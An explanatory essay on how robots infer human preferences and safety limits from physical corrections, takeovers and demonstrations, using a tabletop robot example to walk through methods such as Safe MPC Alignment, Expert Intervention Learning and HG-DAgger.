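Economists have long used this arithmetic to estimate the value of a statistical life. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 on average to lower their risk of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and one fewer of them would be expected to die. Dividing $100 by 1/100,000 also gives $10 million, just as dividing the effort of a push by the reduction in the chance of a fall gives the break-even penalty of 20.

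Many estimates of the value people place on safety come from pay. Workers in dangerous jobs should demand more money than workers in similar safe jobs, and dividing the extra pay by the extra risk gives that value. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, put the average risk of a fatal accident in US private industry at about 1 in 25,000 a year, with much higher risks in farming, fishing and mining. Because jobs offer many combinations of pay and danger, economists can estimate how much extra pay goes with a little extra risk, and so can hope for an actual figure. The person at the table faces a single combination, one push for a 0.05 reduction in risk, and accepts it every time, so the robot can infer only a lower bound.

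Even allowing for all that variation, the estimates differ widely. In a collection of 1,025 estimates that Kniesner and Viscusi reproduce, the median is $9.7 million, but the middle 90% run from below zero to $35.7 million. Some critics doubt that pay reveals the value at all. Gelman (2026), in *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head*, follows the economist Peter Dorman in arguing that there is no evidence workers demand higher wages for deadlier jobs. Readers replied with newer studies that do find extra pay for risk. One objection to a study of fishing crews was that it didn't properly separate the danger of bad weather from the unpleasantness of working in it. A robot has the same difficulty interpreting corrections if its route along the edge is also noisier or passes closer to the person's elbow.

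Resources for the Future's *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* stresses that the economists' figure measures the value of a small reduction in risk, typically around 1 in 10,000, and not the value of saving a particular life. Similarly, pushes at Δp = 0.05 show what the person will do to avoid a 5% chance of a fall. The formula assumes that a guaranteed fall would be exactly 20 times as bad. But the person might refuse to accept a guaranteed fall whatever the benefit, in which case a hard limit may describe their wishes better than a finite penalty.

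### Which options did the person have?

In the calculation, the person had two options on each pass. A robot that assumed the person had different options could draw quite different conclusions from the same ten pushes.

As Pitis discusses, the exponential model has the well-known weakness of treating near-duplicates as separate options. If a chatbot chooses among eleven equally good replies, ten of which are paraphrases of each other, the model gives the paraphrases about 91% of the probability. Similarly, if the tabletop robot listed ten slightly different inward pushes instead of one, a person who doesn't mind a fall would push with probability 0.79 instead of 0.27, only because there are more ways to push. Ten pushes in a row would then have a likelihood of 0.09 under a penalty of zero, compared with 0.000002 when the robot lists a single push. After seeing them, a robot that started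 with equal belief in each penalty would still give penalties of 0 and 20 a combined probability of about 19%. The usual remedy is the nested logit model, which groups similar options and then models the choice between groups.

The robot may also list options that the person never considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright packaging caught their eye, without noticing a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes paying more for fewer peanuts.

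Freedman and her colleagues then simulated people who demonstrated routes through small grids containing lava, while the robot was wrong about which routes they could have shown. The mistake often made no difference to what the robot did afterwards, and the median loss was zero for every type of mistake they tested. But some mistakes caused large losses. In one grid, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, and the best of those passed through lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal, so it learned a badly wrong reward function. In the worst case, a robot can infer the opposite of what the person wants.

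The easiest way to make this mistake at the table is to assume that the person is always watching. Suppose the person pushes on nine passes and misses the tenth because they are looking at their phone. If the penalty is 1,000, the model gives a missed push a probability of about 5 × 10⁻²². Despite the nine pushes, the robot would put the penalty at 100 with 94% confidence, treat 1,000 as practically impossible, and conclude that a fall isn't a catastrophe.

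The problem comes partly from the exact shape of the exponential curve, which the theory doesn't require when there are only two options. Pitis's derivation needs at least three. Its main principle is that the relative probability of two options shouldn't depend on what else is available, and with only two options, any rule that makes the better one more likely as its advantage grows satisfies this. Suppose the robot's model allows for the person acting at random on 2% of passes, however high the stakes. This small allowance changes the conclusion more than dozens of extra pushes would, and after nine pushes and one miss, the robot gives a penalty of 1,000 a probability of 29%.

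### Do ten pushes count as ten observations?

The calculation raised the probability of one push to the tenth power to get the likelihood of ten pushes. Jeon and colleagues combine interventions in the same way, and they state that each choice must be independent of the others, given the person's reward function. People's choices are often more consistent than independence would predict.

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) describes a person who has walked to work by the same slightly longer route for four days. Most people would expect the longer route again on the fifth day. The standard model, given the person's goal of getting to work quickly, still predicts the shorter one, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan tested this model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook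 and deliver soup together, and it predicted the players' next moves no better than random guessing on all three kitchen layouts. Their alternative model assumes that a person settles on a policy, a general way of acting in each situation, and then follows it. This model predicted the moves almost as well as one trained on other people's games.

If the person at the table decided once to push whenever the robot came near the edge and then did so out of habit, the ten pushes might carry little more information than one. The robot's beliefs should then stay near the "after one push" column of the table, with a 28% chance that the penalty is 20 or less. Laidlaw and Dragan's model doesn't discount the repeated pushes as much, because the probability of a policy depends on its total reward over all the passes. Suppose the person chooses between always pushing and never pushing for ten passes.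 If the penalty were zero, the probability of constant pushing would still be only about 0.00005. But if the penalty were 20, where pushing just breaks even, the probability would be 0.5 instead of 0.001. So habit mostly weakens the evidence against penalties close to the break-even point.

Pushes can also depend on each other because the person is thinking ahead. Someone who believes the robot learns from corrections may push once to avoid ten risky passes. That push is worthwhile at any penalty above 2, so the lower bound of 20 no longer holds. After several pushes with no effect, the person would presumably stop trying to teach the robot, so the later pushes would be better evidence about the penalty than the first.

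Within a single task, several pushes may make sense only as parts of one plan. Li, Canberk, Losey and Sadigh studied this in *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections*. Two robot arms carried a full grocery bag towards the wrong side of a table, and a person had to redirect them without squeezing or stretching the bag. The person could push only one arm at a time, so moving the first arm towards the right place deformed the bag a little, and pushing the second arm the same way restored its shape. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation will conclude that the person doesn't care about the bag.

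The method scores the whole sequence of pushes together. For each candidate set of weights, it adds up the reward of the path after every push and subtracts the total effort. It then compares this score with the best score that the same number of pushes could have achieved under those weights. A candidate becomes less likely if some of the pushes would be wasted effort under its weights.

Nine people each corrected the arms in five episodes, and the researchers told them which preferences to convey. The robot picked the right preferences from three candidates 82% of the time when it considered the whole sequence, and 53% of the time when it compared only the first and last paths. When it treated the pushes as independent, it was right 31% of the time, slightly worse than the 33% expected from guessing, and further pushes tended to make its beliefs worse. In an online study, 15 people steered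 simulated robots with arrow keys. Comparing the first and last paths worked about as well as using the whole sequence with one robot, but much less well with two.

The grocery task is a hard test of the assumption that corrections are independent, because it was built so that no single push could be right. The tabletop robot is a simpler case because one inward nudge can fix the whole problem. But its log may still contain dozens of force readings from one continuous nudge, or three quick shoves during one approach to the edge. If the robot counts each of these as a separate decision, it will rule out small penalties after a single pass.

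## From a penalty to a forbidden region

After ten pushes at the edge, the robot still couldn't tell a penalty of 100 from one of 1,000, but the pushes were fairly good evidence of where the person doesn't want it to go. A robot can learn that region directly and treat its border as a safety constraint, a limit it may not cross whatever the gain. It then doesn't need to estimate how bad a fall would be.

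### What a gain can outweigh

Suppose the robot saves 1 point of effort for every centimetre it drives past a line near the edge of the table. The designers set a penalty of 2 points for each of those centimetres, so the robot stays behind the line. Then someone leaves a cup past the line that makes each centimetre worth 3 points, and the robot crosses. A penalty of 100 would have stopped it this time, but a gain of more than 100 would outweigh that penalty too, whereas a constraint forbids crossing however large the gain.

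The shape of the penalty also matters. A penalty that grows with the square of the distance over the line is close to zero for tiny violations, so the robot always goes over a little. With a gain of 1 point per centimetre and a penalty of ρ times the squared distance, the best stopping point is 1/(2ρ) centimetres over the line, which is half a centimetre at ρ = 1 and 0.005 centimetres at ρ = 100. *CSPO* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning under safety limits, notes that smooth penalties typically match a constraint exactly only as ρ goes to infinity. Penalties with a sharp kink at the line, like the per-centimetre penalty, can match it at a finite size under some extra conditions.

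For some problems, no weight on danger gives the right behaviour. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give a small example that fits the table. The robot picks an angle x between 0° and 90° that sets how far out it drives. It tries to minimise cos x, which falls from 1 to 0 as it goes further out, while the danger, sin x, rises from 0 to 1. If the person accepts a danger of up to 0.5, the robot should choose 30°, where cos x is 0.87. If a weight c on danger replaces the limit, the robot minimises cos x + c sin x. It then drives all the way out for any c below 1 and doesn't go out at all for any c above 1. *Position* proves that no value of c makes it choose 30°. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) reports a similar result for a simulated robot called Ant. With a penalty coefficient of 1, its violations were huge, and with a coefficient of 5, it never learned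 to earn any reward.

Constraints aren't the right choice for everything. Ramirez and colleagues recommend penalties for preferences and constraints for non-negotiable requirements, and they accept that a hard limit can impose a sharper boundary than the problem has. A person who would rather the robot didn't scuff the varnish, but wouldn't mind a scuff if the table got cleared before the guests arrived, has a penalty in mind. A person with a child sitting under the table probably has a limit in mind. Corrections could help tell the two apart, because the first person should let the robot closer to the edge when there is more to gain, while the second should push at the same place whatever the robot is fetching.

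Even the second person can't require a zero chance of a fall, because any robot on a table might fall off it. The limit has to apply to something the robot can control, such as its distance from the edge. People can also check a distance limit with a ruler, but they can't check a weight of −0.40 that way. However, the limit doesn't help the robot choose what to do when it can't avoid breaking it. If somebody bumps the table and the robot must either cross the limit or run into a hand, a penalty on each would at least rank the two outcomes.

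### A planner with an unknown limit

Safe MPC Alignment, a method first described in 2024, learns this kind of limit from corrections. MPC stands for model predictive control: the robot uses a model of its own motion to plan a short stretch ahead, makes the first move, and then plans again. Each plan ξ should have the lowest possible cost J(ξ), subject to

g(ξ) = θ · φ(ξ) + φ₀(ξ) ≤ 0

Here φ is a list of features and θ is a list of their weights, which the robot doesn't know. The designers fix φ₀ in advance, because otherwise the robot could double every number in g without moving the limit. They also give the robot J, so it assumes it already knows everything the person wants apart from safety.

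To plan with the limit, the robot minimises

B(ξ, θ) = J(ξ) − γ ln(−g(ξ))

The quantity −g is the safety margin. As it shrinks to zero at the limit, the logarithm makes B grow without bound, so engineers call the logarithmic term a barrier. On the table, let d be the robot's distance from the edge and m the smallest distance the person allows, so that the margin is d − m. Suppose the detour adds 1 point for each extra centimetre of distance. Then B = d − γ ln(d − m), and with γ = 10 the best plan keeps the robot 10 centimetres inside the limit. If the detour instead adds 10 points per centimetre, the margin falls to 1 centimetre, and at 1,000 points it falls to 0.01 centimetres. Raising the number of points further moves the robot closer to the limit but never across it.

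### Reading a push

The method assumes that a person's pushes, averaged over several if need be, point in a direction that lowers B under the person's own weights. In symbols, with a the direction of the push,

a · (−∇J) + (γ / margin) a · (−∇g) ≥ 0

The first term measures how much the push helps the task, and the second how much it helps safety. The safety term is divided by the margin, so its weight grows as the robot approaches the limit. With γ = 10, another centimetre of safety is worth 1 point when the margin is 10 centimetres, 10 points at 1 centimetre and 100 points at a millimetre. This matches the designers' intuition that people near an obstacle stop caring about the goal and concentrate on avoiding a collision.

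The method also assumes that people step in before the robot's plan breaks their limit, since steering a car after it has crashed is useless. Every push therefore shows that the plan was still acceptable when the person intervened and that the push improved it.

The formula doesn't use the strength of the push. *Learning From Human Directional Corrections*, an earlier paper by Jin, Murphey and colleagues, also used direction alone, but to learn an objective instead of a limit. The reason was the overshooting problem described earlier, which gets worse as the robot nears the desired motion. The direction "inward" stays correct however hard the person pushes. In general, half of all possible directions satisfy the assumption, no matter how close the robot is to the desired motion. The drawback is that the method treats a panicked shove and a gentle nudge the same.

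In a simulation of a pendulum with an unknown limit on its angle and speed, Safe MPC Alignment needed about 12 corrections on average, while a method that also used the size of each correction needed about 240. Safe MPC Alignment's designers had adapted the comparison method themselves because they found few existing methods for learning limits from feedback.

### Cutting away the possibilities

The robot starts with a hypothesis space, which here is a box containing every set of weights it will consider. Each push removes the part of the box that conflicts with it.

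With one unknown, the procedure repeatedly halves the range of possible limits. Suppose the robot thinks m lies between 0 and 16 centimetres, γ is 10, and the person's real limit is 5. The robot guesses 8 and drives 18 centimetres from the edge. Under the model, this person wants it at 15, so they push it outward, and the robot rules out every limit above 8. It then guesses 4 and drives at 14 centimetres. The person pushes it inward, which rules out every limit below 4. The robot next guesses 6 and drives at 16 centimetres, and another outward push leaves only limits from 4 to 6, a range of 2 centimetres instead of the original 16.

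With more weights, each push slices the box along a flat surface, and the requirement that the plan was still acceptable can add a second slice. The first slice always passes through the current guess because the robot chose the best plan under that guess. If the guess were right, a small push in any direction would neither help nor hurt. The robot therefore learns from the push only which side of the slice the better weights are on.

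The next guess should therefore come from the middle of the remaining region, where a cut removes a large piece whichever way it runs. A cut through a guess near a corner might remove only a sliver. The exact centre of mass is very hard to compute when there are many weights, so the method uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region. In the pendulum test, choosing guesses at random from the region took almost the same number of corrections on average (11.9, against 11.8 with the ellipsoid's centre), but with more variation and more computing time.

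With r unknown weights, the designers' guarantee is that each cut leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the volume. Suppose also that the weights acceptable to the person include a ball of radius ρ. If every push obeys the assumptions, no cut ever touches that ball, so the remaining volume can't fall below the ball's. The robot must therefore have guessed an acceptable set of weights within

K = ln(volume of ball / volume of box) / ln(1 − 1/r)

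corrections, rounded up.

With two weights, a box of side 10 has an area of 100, and a ball of radius 0.5 is a disc with an area of 0.785, which is 127 times smaller. Each cut leaves at most half, so 7 corrections are enough. With five weights, the box is about 608,000 times larger than the ball and each cut may leave up to 80%, so the bound is 60 corrections. Greater precision adds relatively few corrections. Halving the ball's radius adds 2 with two weights and 16 with five.

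For two weights, the guarantee is slightly too strong. If the remaining region is a triangle, a cut through its centre parallel to one side can leave 5/9 of the area. If every cut left that much, the example would need 9 corrections instead of 7.

The number of weights matters much more. With 20 weights and a box and ball in the same proportions, the bound is about 1,240 corrections, which is more than anyone would give. In practice people stop when the robot's behaviour looks right, which can happen long before the robot has learned all the weights.

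### When no limit fits

The box may not contain any acceptable weights. The designers prove that, in this case, the cuts shrink the set of remaining weights to nothing at a wall of the box. So if the robot has used up its maximum number of corrections and its guess is very close to a wall, it reports that its hypothesis space is probably wrong. In one pendulum test, the designers deliberately chose a box that excluded the true weights, and the method stopped after seven corrections with its guess near a wall.

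This is a useful safeguard, because many learning robots would carry on with the least bad answer. But the proof assumes that suitable weights exist outside the box, so that the robot has the right features but too narrow a range of weights. The theorem doesn't cover cases where no suitable weights exist, which may happen if the person is protecting a stack of papers and every feature concerns the edge. Another approach, situational confidence, makes the robot rely less on a correction that none of its features explains. The check also relies on the pushes being right. A few mistaken pushes can drive the guess to a wall of the box even though the box contained a good answer, or rule out the good answer and leave the guess in the middle. If the maximum is in the hundreds, the person will give up before the robot makes the check.

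### Trials with people

Fifteen people at Arizona State University taught limits to two simulated robots and one real one. In the first game, a drone had to fly through a gate whose position it hadn't been given. In the second, a robot arm had to reach through an unknown slot. People used a keyboard to correct both, and a trial failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the person gave up. To succeed with the drone, a person had to teach it to reach six targets in a row without a collision.

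The real arm carried a watering pot past a sink and had to pour at least 50 grams of water into the sink on the way. People taught the arm by hand, with the nozzle sealed, using at most 15 corrections. The designers put the limits on the arm's position and tilt instead of trying to describe the water.

| Task | Trials per person | Success rate | Corrections per successful trial |
|---|---|---|---|
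| Drone and gate (simulated) | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Arm and slot (simulated) | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Pouring water (real arm) | 5 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

People with no experience of the method could thus teach a workable limit in a few minutes of steering. The drone's limit had 20 weights, so 16 corrections is a tiny fraction of the number the bound allows. But these studies didn't compare the method with any other, so they can't show that people would do worse with another one. The pouring test also counted only the water that reached the sink, so it measured success at the task as much as safety.

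The drone learned much less about the gate than its success rate suggests. All the targets were above the gate, so the drone kept flying too high and people kept steering it down. The limit it learned matched the gate's top edge and almost nothing else. The designers expect it would fail if a target were below the gate. It learned so little partly because each feature covered one small patch of space. A tabletop robot with similar features would learn only about the stretch of edge where the person pushed it.

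### Late pushes and pushes about something else

According to the designers, most failures in these studies came from pushes in the wrong direction. One person began by steering the drone up when it needed to go down, and never recovered. Each cut is permanent, so a single bad push can remove the right answer.

A late push is dangerous in a different way, because it can teach the robot that a position the person finds alarming is allowed. Suppose γ is 1 and the person's limit is 5.5 centimetres from the edge. The robot starts with a range of 0 to 16, guesses that the limit is 8, and drives 9 centimetres from the edge. The person would be happy with 6.5, so they push it outward and the range becomes 0 to 8. The robot then guesses 4 and drives at 5 centimetres, which is closer than the person's limit, and they push it inward in alarm. The method assumes that people push only while the plan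 is still acceptable, so the robot concludes that the limit is below 5 and rules out the true value.

The method lets people press an emergency stop when the robot has already gone too far, then move it back somewhere safe. The method makes no cut after such a stop, which keeps the robot from learning the wrong lesson. But the robot also keeps the same guess, so it may head for the same place again.

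A correction may serve the task and have nothing to do with safety. The formula allows for this as long as J describes the task correctly, since an outward push that shortens the route is a valid correction. But the robot can draw the wrong conclusion when the person wants something that J leaves out. Suppose the robot has narrowed the limit to between 4 and 8 centimetres, and the person nudges it outward because they would like the far cup first. The robot now rules out every limit above 6. If the real limit is 7, the robot has excluded it and kept only limits that are too lax. An inward nudge to protect somebody's newspaper would have the opposite effect and make the robot too cautious. Such pushes may be common, given that the eight operators observed in *Q-OIL* (2026) tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled.

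Hard cuts are so fragile because they treat the person as perfectly reliable, which corresponds to an infinite β in the noisily rational model. Some of the same researchers later addressed this problem for a different kind of feedback, in which people say which of two trajectories is better. Their method, described in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), collects the answers in batches and keeps every hypothesis that agrees with most of a batch. For example, if a batch has ten answers and the method allows for two mistakes, a hypothesis survives if it agrees with at least eight. The true hypothesis always survives as long as no batch contains more mistakes than the method allows.

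They tested this with simulated people who gave wrong answers at a set rate. When 30% of the answers were wrong, a simulated walking robot scored 417 with batch cutting and 277 with a standard method, compared with 473 for a robot that had the true reward function. With no wrong answers, the two methods did about equally well. At the table, the robot would have to wait for ten pushes before drawing any conclusion, and it would be near the edge for all ten. Batch cutting would also fail against a systematic error, such as a person always reacting late, because the late pushes would outnumber the others.

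### How early to react

Safe MPC Alignment also assumes that the person wants a buffer of a particular size, which the designers set through γ. Someone with a limit of 5 centimetres may be comfortable with a robot driving 6 centimetres from the edge. But with γ = 10, a limit of 5 implies a preferred distance of 15 centimetres. The person will keep pushing the robot towards the edge, and the estimated limit will fall from 8 to 4, 2 and 1 until it nears the bottom of its range. The method would then report that no limit fits, although 5 was in the range from the start.

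When the designers varied γ from 0.01 to 10 in simulation, the number of corrections hardly changed. But their simulated person pushed according to the same formula the robot used. The test therefore shows that the method works at many values of γ, but not what happens when the person's γ differs from the robot's.

Zhang and Tron (2026), in *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control*, teach a robot only about the buffer. The system already knows where the obstacles are. A person flies a drone with a hand-held stylus, which pushes back when the drone gets too close to an obstacle. The force is only a warning, and the person stays in control. After a flight, the person replays the recording, feels the forces again, and marks a few moments when they should have been stronger or weaker. The system fills in the corrections between those moments and adjusts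 two numbers for each type of obstacle, which govern how early and how firmly the stylus pushes back.

In one recorded simulator session, this reduced the mean squared difference between the actual and preferred forces by 19% when all obstacles shared the same two numbers, and by 23% when each of two obstacle types had its own pair. In a demonstration with a real drone, the operator asked for a stronger force near one obstacle, a weaker one near another and none near a third, and the resulting forces roughly matched those requests. The evidence is thin. But the third obstacle was still solid even though the operator wanted no warning near it, so a robot that had to infer its position from the operator's reactions could easily have concluded that there was nothing to hit.

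### Limits from demonstrations

A person can also show the robot complete, safe trips and let it work out what they were avoiding. But these demonstrations contain no unsafe examples. If nobody drives near the edge, the area may be forbidden, or there may have been no reason to go there.

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, get around this by assuming that the demonstrator takes nearly the most efficient safe route and that the robot can calculate how efficient each route is. Any clearly more efficient route that the robot could physically have followed must then break some unknown limit. Suppose the person drives the robot 80 centimetres to reach a cup when a 60-centimetre route runs along the edge of the table. The robot divides the table into cells, marks every cell on the demonstrated route as safe, and concludes that the shorter route contains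 at least one unsafe cell, though it can't tell which. By generating many more efficient routes and comparing them with several demonstrations, it can narrow down which cells are unsafe and, under these assumptions, identify some with certainty.

This inference depends on the robot having the right objective function. If the person took a longer route because the short one rattles the cups, and the objective function leaves that out, the robot will wrongly infer a forbidden region. Chou and colleagues point out that treating the limit as another learned penalty would make this worse, because the robot could no longer tell whether the person was avoiding the penalty or preferred the route. It would then struggle to apply the limit to a new task. Corrections have an advantage here because the person is reacting to a particular plan, so the robot has both that plan and the direction in which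 the person wanted to change it.

Both kinds of learning need varied data. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) infers one limit from several tasks and gives conditions under which that limit also keeps the robot safe on new tasks. Without varied data, a robot can learn only part of a limit, as the drone did when it learned only the top of its gate.

A limit learned from safe trips may lie short of the place where the accident happens. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that, under idealised conditions, such methods recover the states from which failure is already inevitable. For example, a robot that drives towards the edge of a table at half a metre per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared needs 12.5 centimetres to stop. No safe demonstration will show it heading for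 the edge at that speed from any closer, so the learned limit includes those 12.5 centimetres as well as the drop. A robot that brakes half as hard needs 25 centimetres at the same speed, so it could follow the first robot's limit and still drive off the table. Corrections probably have the same weakness, since a sensible person pushes at the distance where they think this particular robot can still stop.

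## What takeovers and silence tell the robot

A person who watches a robot clear a table for an hour may touch it for only a minute. They could have stepped in at any point in the other 59 minutes, so letting the robot carry on was also a choice, and the robot can use that choice to work out why they stepped in when they did.

### Quiet passes

Suppose the person takes over on almost every pass near the edge of the table. They may be worried about the edge, or they may dislike having a robot move around with full cups. Either kind of person takes over on 95% of passes near the edge, say. On passes through the middle, someone worried about the edge takes over 5% of the time, and someone worried about the cups takes over 95% of the time. Ten takeovers at the edge are equally likely under both explanations, so the robot can't use them to tell which is right. But one pass through the middle without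 a takeover is 19 times as likely if the person is worried about the edge, and two are 361 times as likely.

Speed and position have to vary independently across the quiet passes. If the robot always drives fast near the edge and slowly in the middle, a quiet slow pass fits equally well with a person who minds the edge and a person who minds speed. To tell them apart, the robot needs a fast pass through the middle or a slow one along the edge.

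The timing of a takeover is also informative. If the robot drives straight at the edge from 40 centimetres away and the person takes over at 12, they tolerated the first 28 centimetres of the approach. In *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) tested whether timing helps, using 3,585 corrections from 120 people. A robot arm was putting blocks into coloured holes, and the researchers tried to infer which position the person was aiming for. Early in a correction, the researchers knew only where the person had grasped the gripper and which way the person had begun to move it. Adding the time of the correction improved the estimate, except when the data included corrections from the last tenth of the robot's motion. Once the person had let go, timing added nothing, because the release position was almost enough to identify the target.

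The moment a person takes over is probably better evidence of where the limit lies than the position where they release the robot. That position is somewhere they are happy for the robot to be, which could be well inside the limit.

### Three labels for one drive

In *Learning from Interventions* (2020), Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues turned this idea into a method called Expert Intervention Learning (EIL). Their longer paper, *Expert Intervention Learning* (2021), added further proofs and experiments. EIL assumes that the person has in mind a good-enough region of states and actions where they see no need to intervene. They leave the robot alone while it stays in that region, even if they would have driven differently. As soon as it leaves, they take over and drive it back.

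After each drive, EIL sorts the log into three groups. It labels the robot's early actions as good enough, because the person let them pass. It labels the robot's last few actions before the takeover as bad. It uses the person's own actions as examples of how to recover.

The robot then learns a score Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. A higher score is worse, and the robot always takes the action with the lowest score. With B as a fixed threshold, the labels become three inequalities:

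- good enough: Q(s, a) ≤ B
- bad: Q(s, a) > B
- recovery: Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ available in that state

Suppose the only feature is edge closeness, from 0 to 1, and B is 0. The person let the robot drive when closeness was 0.2 and 0.4, and took over at 0.8. A score of closeness − 0.6 satisfies the first two inequalities, since it gives −0.4, −0.2 and 0.2. It also satisfies the third if the person steered inward, because any inward action scores lower than carrying on. But 100 × closeness − 60 satisfies them all too, so the robot can learn that the boundary lies between 0.4 and 0.8 but not how bad it is to cross it.

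EIL gives up that information by design. As Spencer and colleagues point out, a robot that has to act optimally everywhere must ask the person about every situation. If the person only wants it to stay out of trouble, the robot only needs to know which side of the boundary an action falls on. It doesn't need to know whether a person who stays quiet when it is 20 or 30 centimetres from the edge prefers one distance to the other.

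Real data rarely satisfy every inequality, so the robot minimises the total amount by which its scores violate them. As published, the penalties are zero when every action scores exactly B, even though such scores don't distinguish good actions from bad ones. Requiring a margin, with bad actions scoring at least B + 1 and good ones at most B − 1, would fix this.

The robot collects a new drive after each update, because a changed robot gets into different situations. Spencer and colleagues prove that, under some mathematical conditions, at least one version of the robot will eventually do almost as well in the situations it brings about as the best single scoring rule could have done on all the data. The proof also covers a robot that has only the first two kinds of label, so it could learn from emergency stops alone, which show no recovery. The guarantee is weak if no available rule fits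 the labels.

### How far back the trouble goes

EIL needs someone to decide how many steps before a takeover count as bad. In experiments with a model car, Spencer and colleagues chose the last 15 because the car planned 15 steps ahead. By the time the person took over, the car had been heading for the bad place for about that long. They considered how far ahead the car planned more important than the driver's reaction time, which was usually much shorter. They report that EIL gradually loses its advantage over methods that learn only from the recovery if the number of steps is chosen poorly.

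Suppose the robot on the table takes ten steps a second, moves 1 centimetre with each, and drives straight at the edge until the person takes over at 10 centimetres. If the robot labels the last 15 steps before the takeover as bad, the bad stretch begins 25 centimetres from the edge, but if it labels only the last 3, the stretch begins at 13 centimetres. A person who needs half a second to react would have decided to take over at 15 centimetres, so with the 3-step label the robot would treat the 2 centimetres after that decision as good enough.

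A long window can also produce conflicting labels. Suppose that on another trip the robot drives along the edge, 20 centimetres away, and the person says nothing. This step is labelled good enough, but the robot has already labelled a step at 20 centimetres bad. The two labels are consistent if the robot's direction is one of the features, because it was driving towards the edge the first time and alongside it the second. If distance is the only feature, no score can satisfy both labels.

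The label also assumes that the robot was doing something wrong in those steps, rather than just doing nothing useful. The operators in *Q-OIL* often stepped in when progress stalled, so a robot that stalls in the middle of the table would get bad labels there.

Wang and Fitzgerald assume that the person's opinion of the robot falls steadily as the intervention approaches, with each step slightly worse than the one before, so they don't need to choose a cut-off. A network trained on these comparisons predicted how long the person would wait before intervening, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for a network trained by comparing the corrected motion with the robot's plan. Comparing only neighbouring steps worked better than comparing every pair, which suggests that a takeover is better evidence that things were getting worse than it is of a complete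 ranking of the steps before it.

### Escaping danger without avoiding it

A simpler method would keep only what the person did after taking over. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) proposed this in *HG-DAgger* as an improvement on DAgger, an older method in which an expert supplies the right action for every state the learner reaches. In DAgger, the expert may have to steer a car that follows the wheel only some of the time or not at all, and people steer badly under those conditions. In HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger), the person takes full control when the car enters an unsafe region and hands it back once the car is safe again. The robot adds those recoveries to its training data and learns to copy them.

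A small counterexample from Spencer and colleagues, adapted here to the table, shows what can go wrong. At the start of each trip, the robot can take the edge route or the inner route. Whenever it takes the edge route, the person takes over and steers it inward. The robot learns to copy this perfectly, so it turns inward whenever it gets close to the edge. The person was never in control at the start of a trip, so the recoveries don't show which route to choose. A robot that heads for the edge every time and then turns away matches the recoveries just as well as one that takes the inner route. EIL can tell these two robots apart because it labels the steps leading to the takeover as bad.

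The counterexample makes HG-DAgger look worse than it usually is. Kelly and colleagues first trained their car on 10,000 examples of ordinary expert driving, which would have included how to begin a trip, before adding recoveries. The car had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. In tests on a real car with simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger version had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger version had one collision and left the road once, and a version trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that they had too little data from the real car to draw firm conclusions.

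They also used the moments of takeover to set a threshold for the learner's "doubt". The learner was a group of neural networks, and its doubt was how much the networks disagreed. They recorded the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of those values to get the threshold. In simulation, the car collided about 12 times as often per metre when it started in a state above the threshold as in one below it. However, they used the threshold only to assess the finished car, not to keep it out of danger. Doubt also measures unfamiliarity, so after dozens of recoveries at the edge of a table, the edge might be one of the places where the networks agree best, even though it is still dangerous.

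Later work suggests that robots do pick up a habit of recovering. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave operators a headset that drew the robot arm's planned motion in the air, so that they could step in before an error. Operators without the headset watched the arm itself and often stepped in after the error. Robots trained on corrections made without the headset made unnecessary recovery movements about ten times as often as those trained on corrections made with it.

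Correcting earlier did not reliably make the robots more successful, however. When they only copied the corrections, early ones changed the success rate from 48% to 40% at folding a towel and from 20% to 36% at putting a lemon in a drawer, with 25 trials for each figure. Early corrections were better on all four tasks only when the robot also learned which of its own plans the operator had rejected. It then folded the towel successfully 68% of the time with early corrections and 36% with late ones. As in EIL, the robot seems to need examples of what it should have stopped doing. Combining early and late corrections also worked badly under this training. A robot that learned from both never cooked the carrot, though it had done so in about half the trials with early corrections alone.

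### The one-tenth-scale car

Spencer and colleagues compared EIL with HG-DAgger on a one-tenth-scale model car that had to follow a rough path around a sharp corner without hitting anything. At each step, the car scored 64 short manoeuvres by whether they crossed a boundary, how sharply they curved, how near they came to an obstacle and how far they strayed from the path. Every method started with very bad weights and one complete demonstration, and learned over 24 drives. A human driver supervised and took over to prevent collisions and jerky steering.

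| | Expert steps until collision-free | Total steps until collision-free | Final jerkiness | Final mean distance to obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | never | never | 0.0090 | 0.341 m |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |

Compared with EIL, HG-DAgger needed less help from the expert and half as much driving to learn to take the corner safely, and it ended up staying slightly further from obstacles. EIL steered much more smoothly, almost as smoothly as the human. Spencer and colleagues attribute the difference to HG-DAgger learning mostly from recoveries, which tend to be abrupt, while EIL also learned from the long, smooth stretches when the driver didn't intervene.

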